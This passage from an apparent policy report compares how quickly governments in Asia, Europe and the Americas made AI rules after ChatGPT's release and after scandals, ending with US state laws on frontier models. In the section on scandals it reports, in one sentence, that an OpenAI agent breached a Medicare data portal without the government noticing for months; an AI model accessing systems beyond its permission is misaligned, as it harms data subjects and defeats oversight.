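The theory fits the dates less well. The CAC published its strictest draft in April 2023, when the leadership's confidence had already fallen, which Singer and Sheehan have to explain as regulators following their established habits. The State Council then listed the general law during the two years of supposed loosening and dropped it in 2025, just after DeepSeek had restored confidence. A weak economy might explain the omission, but Singer and Sheehan observe that the two factors now point in opposite directions, so the theory gives no clear prediction. Two factors and four periods are also very little data,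 and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries between the periods knowing what had happened in each.

### South Korea votes in the middle of a crisis

Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016 caused an early surge of public attention in South Korea. Within days, the government announced about one trillion won (roughly $860 million) for AI research over five years. The plan contained no rules. A member of the National Assembly introduced the first general AI bill in July 2020, when American coverage of AI was low.

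In South Korea, the surge in public attention after ChatGPT's release seemed to create an opportunity to legislate. In February 2023, a National Assembly subcommittee merged seven bills into one text, which already included duties for high-risk AI. The text went no further and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly started again, and on 26 November 2024 the science committee approved a text that combined nineteen bills.

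A week later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly overturned the declaration within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. It passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1 and impeached the acting president the next day. AI is very unlikely to have been the focus of public attention that month. The crisis neither caused nor prevented the vote, since the committee had already approved the bill and both main parties supported it. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal and favourable politics were enough to pass the law without a surge in public attention.

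The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. Stanford HAI describes it as a framework combining support for the industry with safeguards to build trust. Providers must tell users when a product uses generative AI, and "high-impact" systems carry further duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any fines until at least January 2027.

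### Japan waits, then asks for little

Japan had no AI bill when ChatGPT came out, and during the surge in public attention that followed, it focused on diplomacy and voluntary guidelines. In May 2023 it used its G7 presidency to start talks on principles for advanced AI. In February 2024 a team from the governing party proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, but the government did not adopt them.

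The cabinet sent parliament a different bill on 28 February 2025. The lower house passed it on 24 April and the upper house on 28 May. Most of it took effect when it was promulgated on 4 June, and the rest on 1 September. The law requires the government to write a national AI plan and, as Stanford HAI notes, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. Businesses must cooperate with government policy, but the law imposes no fines. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice.

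Japan's bill reached parliament about five weeks after DeepSeek's release, but an expert group had been preparing it since August 2024. Parliament passed it in three months, while South Korea took more than four years from its first bill. Some of that difference must come from the lack of fines in the Japanese law, which left nobody with much reason to block it. One would expect this from Baumgartner's argument about friction.

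### Canada and Brazil run out of time

Canada still has no general AI law, although its government had already proposed one when public attention surged. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act on 16 June 2022, more than five months before ChatGPT's release, as part of a bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations.

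In November 2023 the industry minister sent the committee studying the bill a long set of amendments. The amendments named the classes of high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose AI, much as the European Parliament had done in June. Unlike the EU's negotiators, Canada's committee did not finish. Its members had a lot of new text to examine, and disputes over the privacy sections held up the AI sections as well. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. An election followed in April, and the new minister for AI said the government would put less emphasis on regulation.

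The bill might have passed in 2023 if it had never been amended, though nobody can know because the government needed other parties' votes. The Canadian case is at least consistent with Wolfe's finding that attention slows bills that are already moving.

Brazil's AI bill was mostly not a response to ChatGPT, because its first draft was written almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The lower house had passed a short bill of general principles in September 2021. The Senate wanted a stronger bill and asked a commission of legal experts to draft it. The commission delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release and on the same day that EU ministers adopted their position on the AI Act. The president of the Senate introduced it as a bill on 3 May 2023, in the middle of the surge in public attention.

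The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, after taking social networks' content-selection algorithms off the list of high-risk systems. The bill then went to the lower house, which formed a special committee in spring 2025 and postponed its vote to 2026. At the end of 2025, three years after the experts delivered their draft, Brazil still had no general AI law. Stanford HAI counts three Brazilian laws on AI up to then, all narrower in scope.

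### Much attention and little law in the United Kingdom and India

The United Kingdom passed no general AI law in this period. In March 2023, during the surge in public attention, the government published a policy paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new statute. In November it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test advanced models. The government argued that it should understand the technology before legislating.

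The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but named no bill. By the summer of 2025, ministers had postponed legislation until at least the next parliamentary session and were talking about a wider bill that might also cover copyright, but they had published no draft. The only formal text was a bill that a single member of the House of Lords introduced in November 2023. It passed that chamber the following May and lapsed when the prime minister called the election.

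Stanford HAI credits Britain with six AI laws, so the country is not opposed to AI legislation as such. But it has no general AI law of the kind that two years of public attention and an election promise might have produced. As Downs would have expected, the attention led to an institution that outlasted it, though the institution was set up without a statute.

Coverage and statutes are even less connected in India. The number of AI stories on the five India-based sites in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample rose about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, at the height of that rise, the technology ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI's growth. In November 2025 it published guidelines that again relied on existing laws.

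India's executive has acted on AI more often than the count of one law suggests. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get government permission before releasing unreliable AI models to the public, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors protested. In February 2026, after a four-month consultation, the ministry amended its rules for online platforms, without a vote in Parliament, to require labels on AI-generated media. A researcher who counted only India's statutes would see no response to attention and would miss several responses in notices and rules.

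### What explains the differences?

Executive power best explains how quickly governments acted. China's agencies took three months to turn a draft on generative AI into a rule, and India's ministry changed its instructions in two weeks. But a government that can act quickly may not want to. The British government has not passed an AI bill, though it has had a large majority since July 2024 and could probably have done so at any time.

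Elections and parliamentary terms mostly explain why bills fail. South Korea's merged bill, Canada's proposed act and the British Lords bill all died because a session or term ended. China's agencies face no such deadline, so a delayed draft there does not lapse. In a parliament, a surge of attention late in the term may produce a bill that dies and is reintroduced under a new number in a quieter year, which makes it harder to link laws to attention.

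The EU's influence is clearer in the content of other countries' bills than in their timing. Brazil's bill sorts AI systems by risk, and the Canadian and Korean texts set special duties for high-impact systems. Brazil's Senate and South Korea's Assembly voted within 16 days of each other, about nine months after the European Parliament, and legislators may have been waiting to see the EU's final version. However, South Korea's first bill came before the European Commission's proposal. Japan and Britain also watched the EU process but chose different approaches.

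Industrial policy helps explain how strict the rules are. China softened its draft, Japan left out fines, South Korea suspended them, and Britain and India held back from general laws, and all of them said they wanted a strong AI industry. But a government can give that reason at any time, so it explains little about when a law passed.

Of the measures described here, only China's generative AI rules have a first text and a decisive step that both plausibly responded to the surge in attention after ChatGPT's release. The surge also changed the text of Canada's bill and may have hurried the introduction of Brazil's. The evidence that attention affected timing is weakest for the legislative votes in South Korea, Brazil and Japan, which came two years or more after ChatGPT's release, in months that the available data don't classify as a surge or a lull.

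These countries also allow a rough version of the test proposed earlier, of whether governments with a formal draft at the start of a surge legislate sooner and more often. On 30 November 2022, China, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the EU had a formal AI text of some kind, while Japan, Britain and India had no general one. By the end of 2025, three of the five with a text had adopted a general AI law or, in China's case, a broad rule on generative AI. Japan was the only one of the other three to do so. If the four governments that acted had been picked at random from the eight, there would have been a 50% chance that at least three of them had a text. So the comparison doesn't support Kingdon on whether laws pass. It supports him slightly more on speed, because Japan was the last of the four to act, but the chance of that in a random order is one in four.

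Eight governments are too few for a real test, and the classification is debatable. China's existing rule covered deep synthesis and was not a draft of the later measures. If China were counted as having no draft, each group would have two successes and the advantage in speed would also disappear.

### The lags compared

For China, where no legislature votes on these rules, the table uses the signature in place of the decisive vote. For Brazil, it uses the Senate vote. Lags are in completed months, and the last column counts from ChatGPT's release, whether or not the measure responded to it.

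| Measure | First formal text | Decisive vote | Signature or promulgation | Application | First text to decisive step | ChatGPT to decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis rules | 28 Jan 2022 | None needed | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 9 months | 5 days before release |
| China, generative AI measures | 11 Apr 2023 | None needed | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 2 months (90 days) | 7 months |
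| China, labelling rules | Sep 2024 | None needed | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 5 months | 27 months |
| EU, AI Act | Apr 2021 | Mar 2024 | Jun 2024 | In stages from Feb 2025 | 34 months | 15 months |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Jul 2020 | 26 Dec 2024 | 21 Jan 2025 | 22 Jan 2026, without fines for at least a year | 53 months | 24 months |
| Japan, AI promotion act | 28 Feb 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 Jun 2025 | 4 Jun and 1 Sep 2025 | 3 months | 29 months |
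| Brazil, Senate AI bill | 6 Dec 2022 | 10 Dec 2024, one chamber | None by end of 2025 | – | 24 months | 24 months |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | 16 Jun 2022 | None; bill died 6 Jan 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom, general AI bill | No government text by end of 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| India, general AI law | No government text by end of 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |

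## How fast do scandals and accidents lead to AI rules?

Executive power best explained which governments moved quickly after ChatGPT's release, and responses to individual scandals and accidents follow the same pattern. In the best-known cases, regulators that already had the necessary legal power acted within 6 to 22 days, while legislatures that wrote new law took 6 to 19 months. But these cases are well known partly because a government acted, and most recorded AI incidents have probably led to no rule.

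Unless stated otherwise, the lags below run from the event to the day a regulator issued its order or a law received its final signature or adoption.

### Regulators that already had the power

On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that the authority opened the case on its own initiative, after both the breach and heavy media coverage of ChatGPT. It acted under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018.

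The authority objected that OpenAI did not inform people about the data it collected, had no legal basis for training on that data, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. None of these four findings was about the breach, and most were presumably just as true when ChatGPT came out. The breach seems to have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the lag is 120 days.

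The block was short. In *ChatGPT*, a notice on its website, Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy) offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met its conditions by 30 April, and the service returned on 28 April. The penalty took far longer. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the authority's formal objections to January 2024, its decision to fine OpenAI to November 2024, and a Rome court's annulment of the fine to March 2026, almost three years after the block. According to PPC Land, the court ruled that Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI and did not find the company innocent.

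California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, 22 days after an accident in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the day after the accident and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another agency that the car had moved again, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It therefore lacked the full video for half of the time between the accident and the suspension. The DMV suspended the permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented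 safety information. Existing regulations let it suspend permits immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded to fake Biden calls in 18 days, but it had less to do than that speed suggests. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reports that there were 9,581 calls and that the recording cost $150. On 8 February, the FCC released a ruling that callers need people's prior consent to use AI-generated voices.

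The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), applies a 1991 law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC had already written in November 2023 that voice cloning appeared to fall under this law. On 16 January, five days before the Biden robocalls, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to confirm that view, which no commenter opposed. The body of the ruling mentions the Biden call only in a footnote. The scandal may have sped up the ruling, but it can't have influenced the content much.

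Procedure also helped the FCC act quickly. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that the agency can clarify an existing rule without the notice-and-comment process it typically needs for a new one. A separate FCC proposal, to make political advertisers disclose AI-generated content, did need that process and was still pending when the law firm Perkins Coie wrote about it later in 2024. The FCC did not need its ruling to punish the consultant behind the calls, whom it fined $6 million under a 2009 law for displaying a false caller number.

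The shortest lag, at six days, is the most misleading. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways by restricting permits the company already held, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* adds that the DMV had imposed earlier restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, so the lag is almost six months if counted from then.

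Much of the news coverage came after California decided to ban Waymo from its freeways, so that coverage can't have prompted the ban. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a video of the second incident spread widely in the week of the ban. However, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV announced the ban only on 17 November.

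Three of these four decisions applied to a single company, and the fourth interpreted an old law. None created a new legal duty for an industry, which is what legislatures usually try to do.

### New laws on deepfakes and chatbots

In October 2023, teenagers in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude images of girls at their schools. Similar images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X in January 2024. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act that June. The Senate passed it in December, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the Congress ended, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in January 2025. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about nineteen months after the school cases.

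The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Members of Congress had been proposing to make sharing such images a federal crime since 2016, and one had introduced a bill on intimate deepfakes in May 2023, five months before the school cases, but those bills did not contain the 48-hour duty. The Act partly fits Kingdon's account of waiting proposals and partly Birkland's account of events that expose a failure. Platforms had a further year to prepare, so the removal duty began to apply 31 months after the school cases.

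California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, shows how much the lag between an event and a law depends on which event is counted. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company in October. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025. In April, 16-year-old Adam Raine killed himself in California, and on 26 August his parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, about 20 months after Setzer's death and seven weeks after the Raines' lawsuit.

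| Starting event | Lag to signature of SB 243 | Did the bill exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Setzer's death, February 2024 | 19 months | No |
| Lawsuit over Setzer's death, October 2024 | Almost 12 months | No |
| Raine's death, April 2025 | 6 months | Yes |
| Lawsuit over Raine's death, August 2025 | 48 days | Yes |

California legislators had been working on their bill for seven months, and the state Senate had passed a version in June, by the time US lawmakers and regulators renewed their scrutiny of AI companions, which Stanford HAI dates to 26 August 2025. Counting from that date would wrongly suggest that California wrote and passed the law in seven weeks. The lawsuit over Setzer's death is the best starting point, because most people learned of the case then and the bill followed about three months later.

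The final law requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human and to have safety protocols for suicidal thoughts, with extra safeguards for minors. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits in the last weeks of the session, so the second burst of attention didn't simply make the text stricter.

### One scandal in several countries

From late December 2025, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, put the peak at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Many governments faced the same event at once, so their responses are easier to compare than responses to separate scandals.

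Again, authorities with existing powers acted first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, about two weeks after the images began to spread, and lifted their blocks within weeks. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, both under existing laws on online platforms. Neither regulator had a deadline for reaching a decision.

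Britain's Parliament had also voted in June 2025 to make it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026. The scandal therefore affected when the offence took effect, but Parliament had approved its text before the scandal.

The US Senate voted on 13 January for a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images. Senators had written the bill in January 2024, within days of the Taylor Swift images, and the Senate passed it that year, but it lapsed in the House. The Senate could vote quickly this time because the text was two years old and no senator objected.

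The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus before the scandal. Parliament and the Council then added a ban on AI systems that make the kind of images involved, and the Council adopted the law about six months after the images began to spread.

Australia is still planning its response to a different kind of incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government was unaware of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If a law follows, its lag will be three months shorter when counted from September instead of June, a choice of starting date that also arises with the missing video in the Cruise case.

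### What separates fast cases from slow ones?

| Case | Lag | Power already in law? | Text ready before the event? | Identifiable victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's freeway bar on Waymo | 6 days | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 10 days | Yes | Not needed | No |
| US ruling on AI-voiced calls | 18 days | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| California's suspension of Cruise | 22 days | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
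| EU ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | 6 months | No | No, but a suitable bill was pending | Yes |
| California's SB 243, from the first lawsuit | 12 months | No | No | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, from the school cases | 19 months | No | Partly | Yes |

The four cases with an existing legal power all had shorter lags than the three without one. If such powers had nothing to do with the order of the lags, this would happen only once in 35 times. This is not a proper significance test, because the cases are not a random sample. The comparison is also a little unfair to legislatures, which need a majority to pass a rule that may last for decades, while an agency can suspend a permit and restore it later.

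Regulators may not use their powers in full. The DMV could have barred Waymo from freeways in May 2026 but chose milder restrictions. How quickly a regulator acts after the last incident in a series is also a poor guide to how long it tolerated the earlier ones.

Rules don't seem to need an identifiable victim to come quickly. The two fastest cases had none, and Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone. Victims may matter more to legislatures, which need a reason to put one subject ahead of others. All three laws in the table followed harm to particular people, but without a law that had no victim for comparison, we can't tell whether victims made a difference.

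A ready draft mattered less than one might expect from Kingdon's work. The EU's ban had the newest text of the three laws but the shortest lag, because legislators could add it to a bill that was already under way and had a firm deadline. The Take It Down Act drew on older ideas but twice needed its own floor time in both chambers.

Weak opposition probably helped too. The closest comparison is in California, where Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Both bills followed the same deaths and reached him in the same weeks, but technology companies had fought much harder against AB 1064. Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might keep minors from using such products at all, so the veto could reflect its content as much as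 the lobbying. Opposition was also weak in the other cases. Nobody opposed the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, and large platforms, including Meta, supported the Take It Down Act, though digital-rights groups warned that it would lead to the removal of lawful speech.

Only one of the seven decisions, Italy's, came during a confirmed surge in general attention to AI. The Waymo ban came in autumn 2026, which may turn out to be a surge, and there isn't enough data to classify the months of the other five. A scandal can dominate the news in one city, or among parents, without much changing the total number of stories about AI. Studies that compare laws only with overall attention would therefore miss most of these links between scandals and rules.

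### Incidents that led to no rule

All the lags above come from cases in which a government acted, which makes governments look faster than they are. Suppose ten scandals occur and four lead to laws, after 6, 10, 14 and 18 months. The average lag is 12 months, but that leaves out most of the scandals, because six of the ten have not led to a law. A better estimate would start from a list of incidents chosen without looking at what governments did next, and would include those that have had no response yet.

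Some widely covered incidents seem to have led to no new rules. In early 2024, news spread worldwide that an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup had paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, but no government seems to have written a rule because of it. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and produced antisemitic posts after an update loosened its filters. Stanford HAI describes how xAI, the company behind Grok, deleted posts, suspended the chatbot's text replies and issued a statement, but mentions no new rule. It is hard to prove that no rule followed anywhere, since officials can cite an old scandal in support of a later bill.

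An accident can also lead to a government order but no new law. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the state's governor suspended the company's testing there eight days later. Congress was already considering a bill on self-driving cars, but let it die that year. The bill would mostly have made the cars easier to test and sell. Although the accident had an identifiable victim and a bill was already drafted, the bill did not solve the problem that the accident had revealed.

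The opposite mistake is to credit a scandal with a rule that was already finished. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong publicly described how fraudsters used deepfakes of him to deceive fans, and called for stronger legal protection. Stanford HAI dates his remarks to 9 March, five days before China published its labelling rules for AI-generated content. A program that matched events with rules would record a five-day lag, although officials had already signed the text when he spoke.

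Incident counts give a rough idea of how rare legal responses are. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review reports of harm or near-harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, up 55 per cent. Stanford HAI's 2025 counts of G20 laws, US state laws and US federal regulations, given earlier, total 219. That is about 1.7 incidents in 2025 for every rule, which could suggest that governments are keeping up.

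But most of those rules had nothing to do with a particular incident, and the total leaves out orders like Italy's and all of China's departmental rules. The incident count is also uncertain. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in several languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months. That pace would produce about 3,900 incidents a year, or 18 for every rule. The trends are a little more informative than the ratios. US state laws grew by only 15 per cent in 2025 and federal regulations did not grow at all, so recorded incidents are growing faster than American rules.

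Both databases also depend heavily on the press, and the AI Incident Database draws mostly on English-language reports. A surge in attention can raise the number of recorded incidents even if AI does no more harm than before. Using these counts to show that harm, rather than attention, drives lawmaking would be circular.

Some harms build up from many small cases and never become incidents. Gomez and colleagues took eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response and tested them on ten cases. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for harm that accumulates. The Grok images qualified only when counted together, because a single image did not look serious enough. The paper finds the same weakness in existing law. California's law on frontier models, for example, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,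 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The paper also cites an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT. That harm has no starting date, so nobody can measure how long legislation took to follow it. California legislators considered rules for chatbots after one boy's death led to a lawsuit, although many other users may already have been at risk.

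## How did public attention affect US laws on the most powerful AI models?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. All three laws descend from a California bill that failed in 2024. Surges in public attention seem to have had little effect on when the three laws passed. Attention had more effect on the federal government in 2026, when the president acted within weeks and Congress produced many bills but no law.

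### The first attempt and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026.

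California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, during what may have been a short surge in general coverage of AI. The bill then became a national story, and technology companies, investors and several members of Congress campaigned against it. In August, legislators dropped a proposed regulatory division from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Even with these concessions, the Senate's final vote was closer than its first, at 30 to 9, and the Assembly voted 48 to 16. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of how a conflict draws in new participants, though the attention here was more to the bill than to AI in general.

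Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academic experts to advise the state on what to do next.

### Did the second attempt improve the text?

The experts published their report in June 2025. It favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, that January, and he added its main safety duties in July. The Senate gave the bill final approval in September by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

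SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to build in a shutdown capability or ban the release of dangerous models. The July text would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

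In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the expert group's recommendations and stressed that it had passed with votes from both parties. The sponsors could add that SB 1047 imposed no duties because it never became law, while SB 53 has applied since January 2026. SB 53's requirement to publish a document and follow it is also fairly clear to companies and officials. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care for a technology with no settled safety practices.

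Critics argue that the state gave up the parts that mattered. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. They also lowered the maximum penalties. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For the cheapest model it covered, the maximum fine for a first violation was at least $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

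Newsom's own explanation of the veto gives the critics some support. He faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and narrowed the focus further by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also dropped the liability and the release ban, which the industry had fought. The expert report is still a real difference between the two attempts, because it gave legislators a reasoned basis for starting with disclosure. On balance, SB 53 is easier to follow and enforce, but it constrains companies much less.

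Public attention doesn't explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded. September 2024 and September 2025 are both unclassified months, and the available data don't suggest that interest in AI differed much between them. The text, the strength of the opposition and the governor's position all changed. These changes look like the gradual rewriting that Kingdon called softening.

### New York and Illinois follow California

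New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The bill as passed banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the wording close to SB 53's. They also created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

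In both states the governor decided the final outcome, and the ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped. Judging a law by the vote on its bill can be misleading. In New York, 177 legislators voted for a text that never took effect in that form.

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's law and New York's amended one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies* reports votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July.

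The main addition in the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual independent audit, which California had dropped twice. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and assesses whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

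To get the bill passed, legislators amended it to delay the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and to clarify that it creates no new civil liability. Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Critics also doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. The delay may help with that, but it also means the audits will begin about nineteen months after the vote.

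| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York | Illinois |
| Main duty | Reasonable care; no release of models with unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | Sources disagree | Yearly from 2028 |
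| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed July 2026 |
| Start of duties | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |

The sources disagree about audits in New York. Carson reports that a company must have a single audit when it becomes large enough to qualify, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either older law. The Illinois reporting and audit rules in the table match the summary in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which also gives the reporting periods for the other two states.

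An event might have mattered most in Illinois. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. The Illinois Senate voted 44 days later, and the bill's House sponsor alluded to Mythos at the signing. But the legislature's regular session ends on 31 May, so a vote in late May was likely anyway, and most of the bill's text came from California legislation of the year before. Mythos may have helped win votes or restore the audits, but it is unlikely to have determined when the Senate voted.

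According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans, and a floor amendment later replaced its whole text. A separate bill, SB 3312, had the same title as the final law and already contained the safety framework and incident reports. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to a committee on 22 May 2026, the day after it passed SB 315. As with the CARES Act, SB 315's introduction date is far too early to show when the AI legislation began, and it even predates SB 53's safety duties.

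### What presidents did without Congress

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release, after China's rules on generative AI and after the date usually given for the end of the surge in public attention. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. By then the Commerce Department had proposed making the reporting requirement permanent but had not finalized the rule.

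The federal government moved much faster in 2026. In early June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) call the government's actions in June an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

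Another burst of activity followed in the autumn. In the second week of September, news spread that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned. Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Within days, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development and AI-related shares fell worldwide. On 4 October, less than four weeks after the resignation, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the developers comply, the audits that California rejected will begin a year before the Illinois law requires them.

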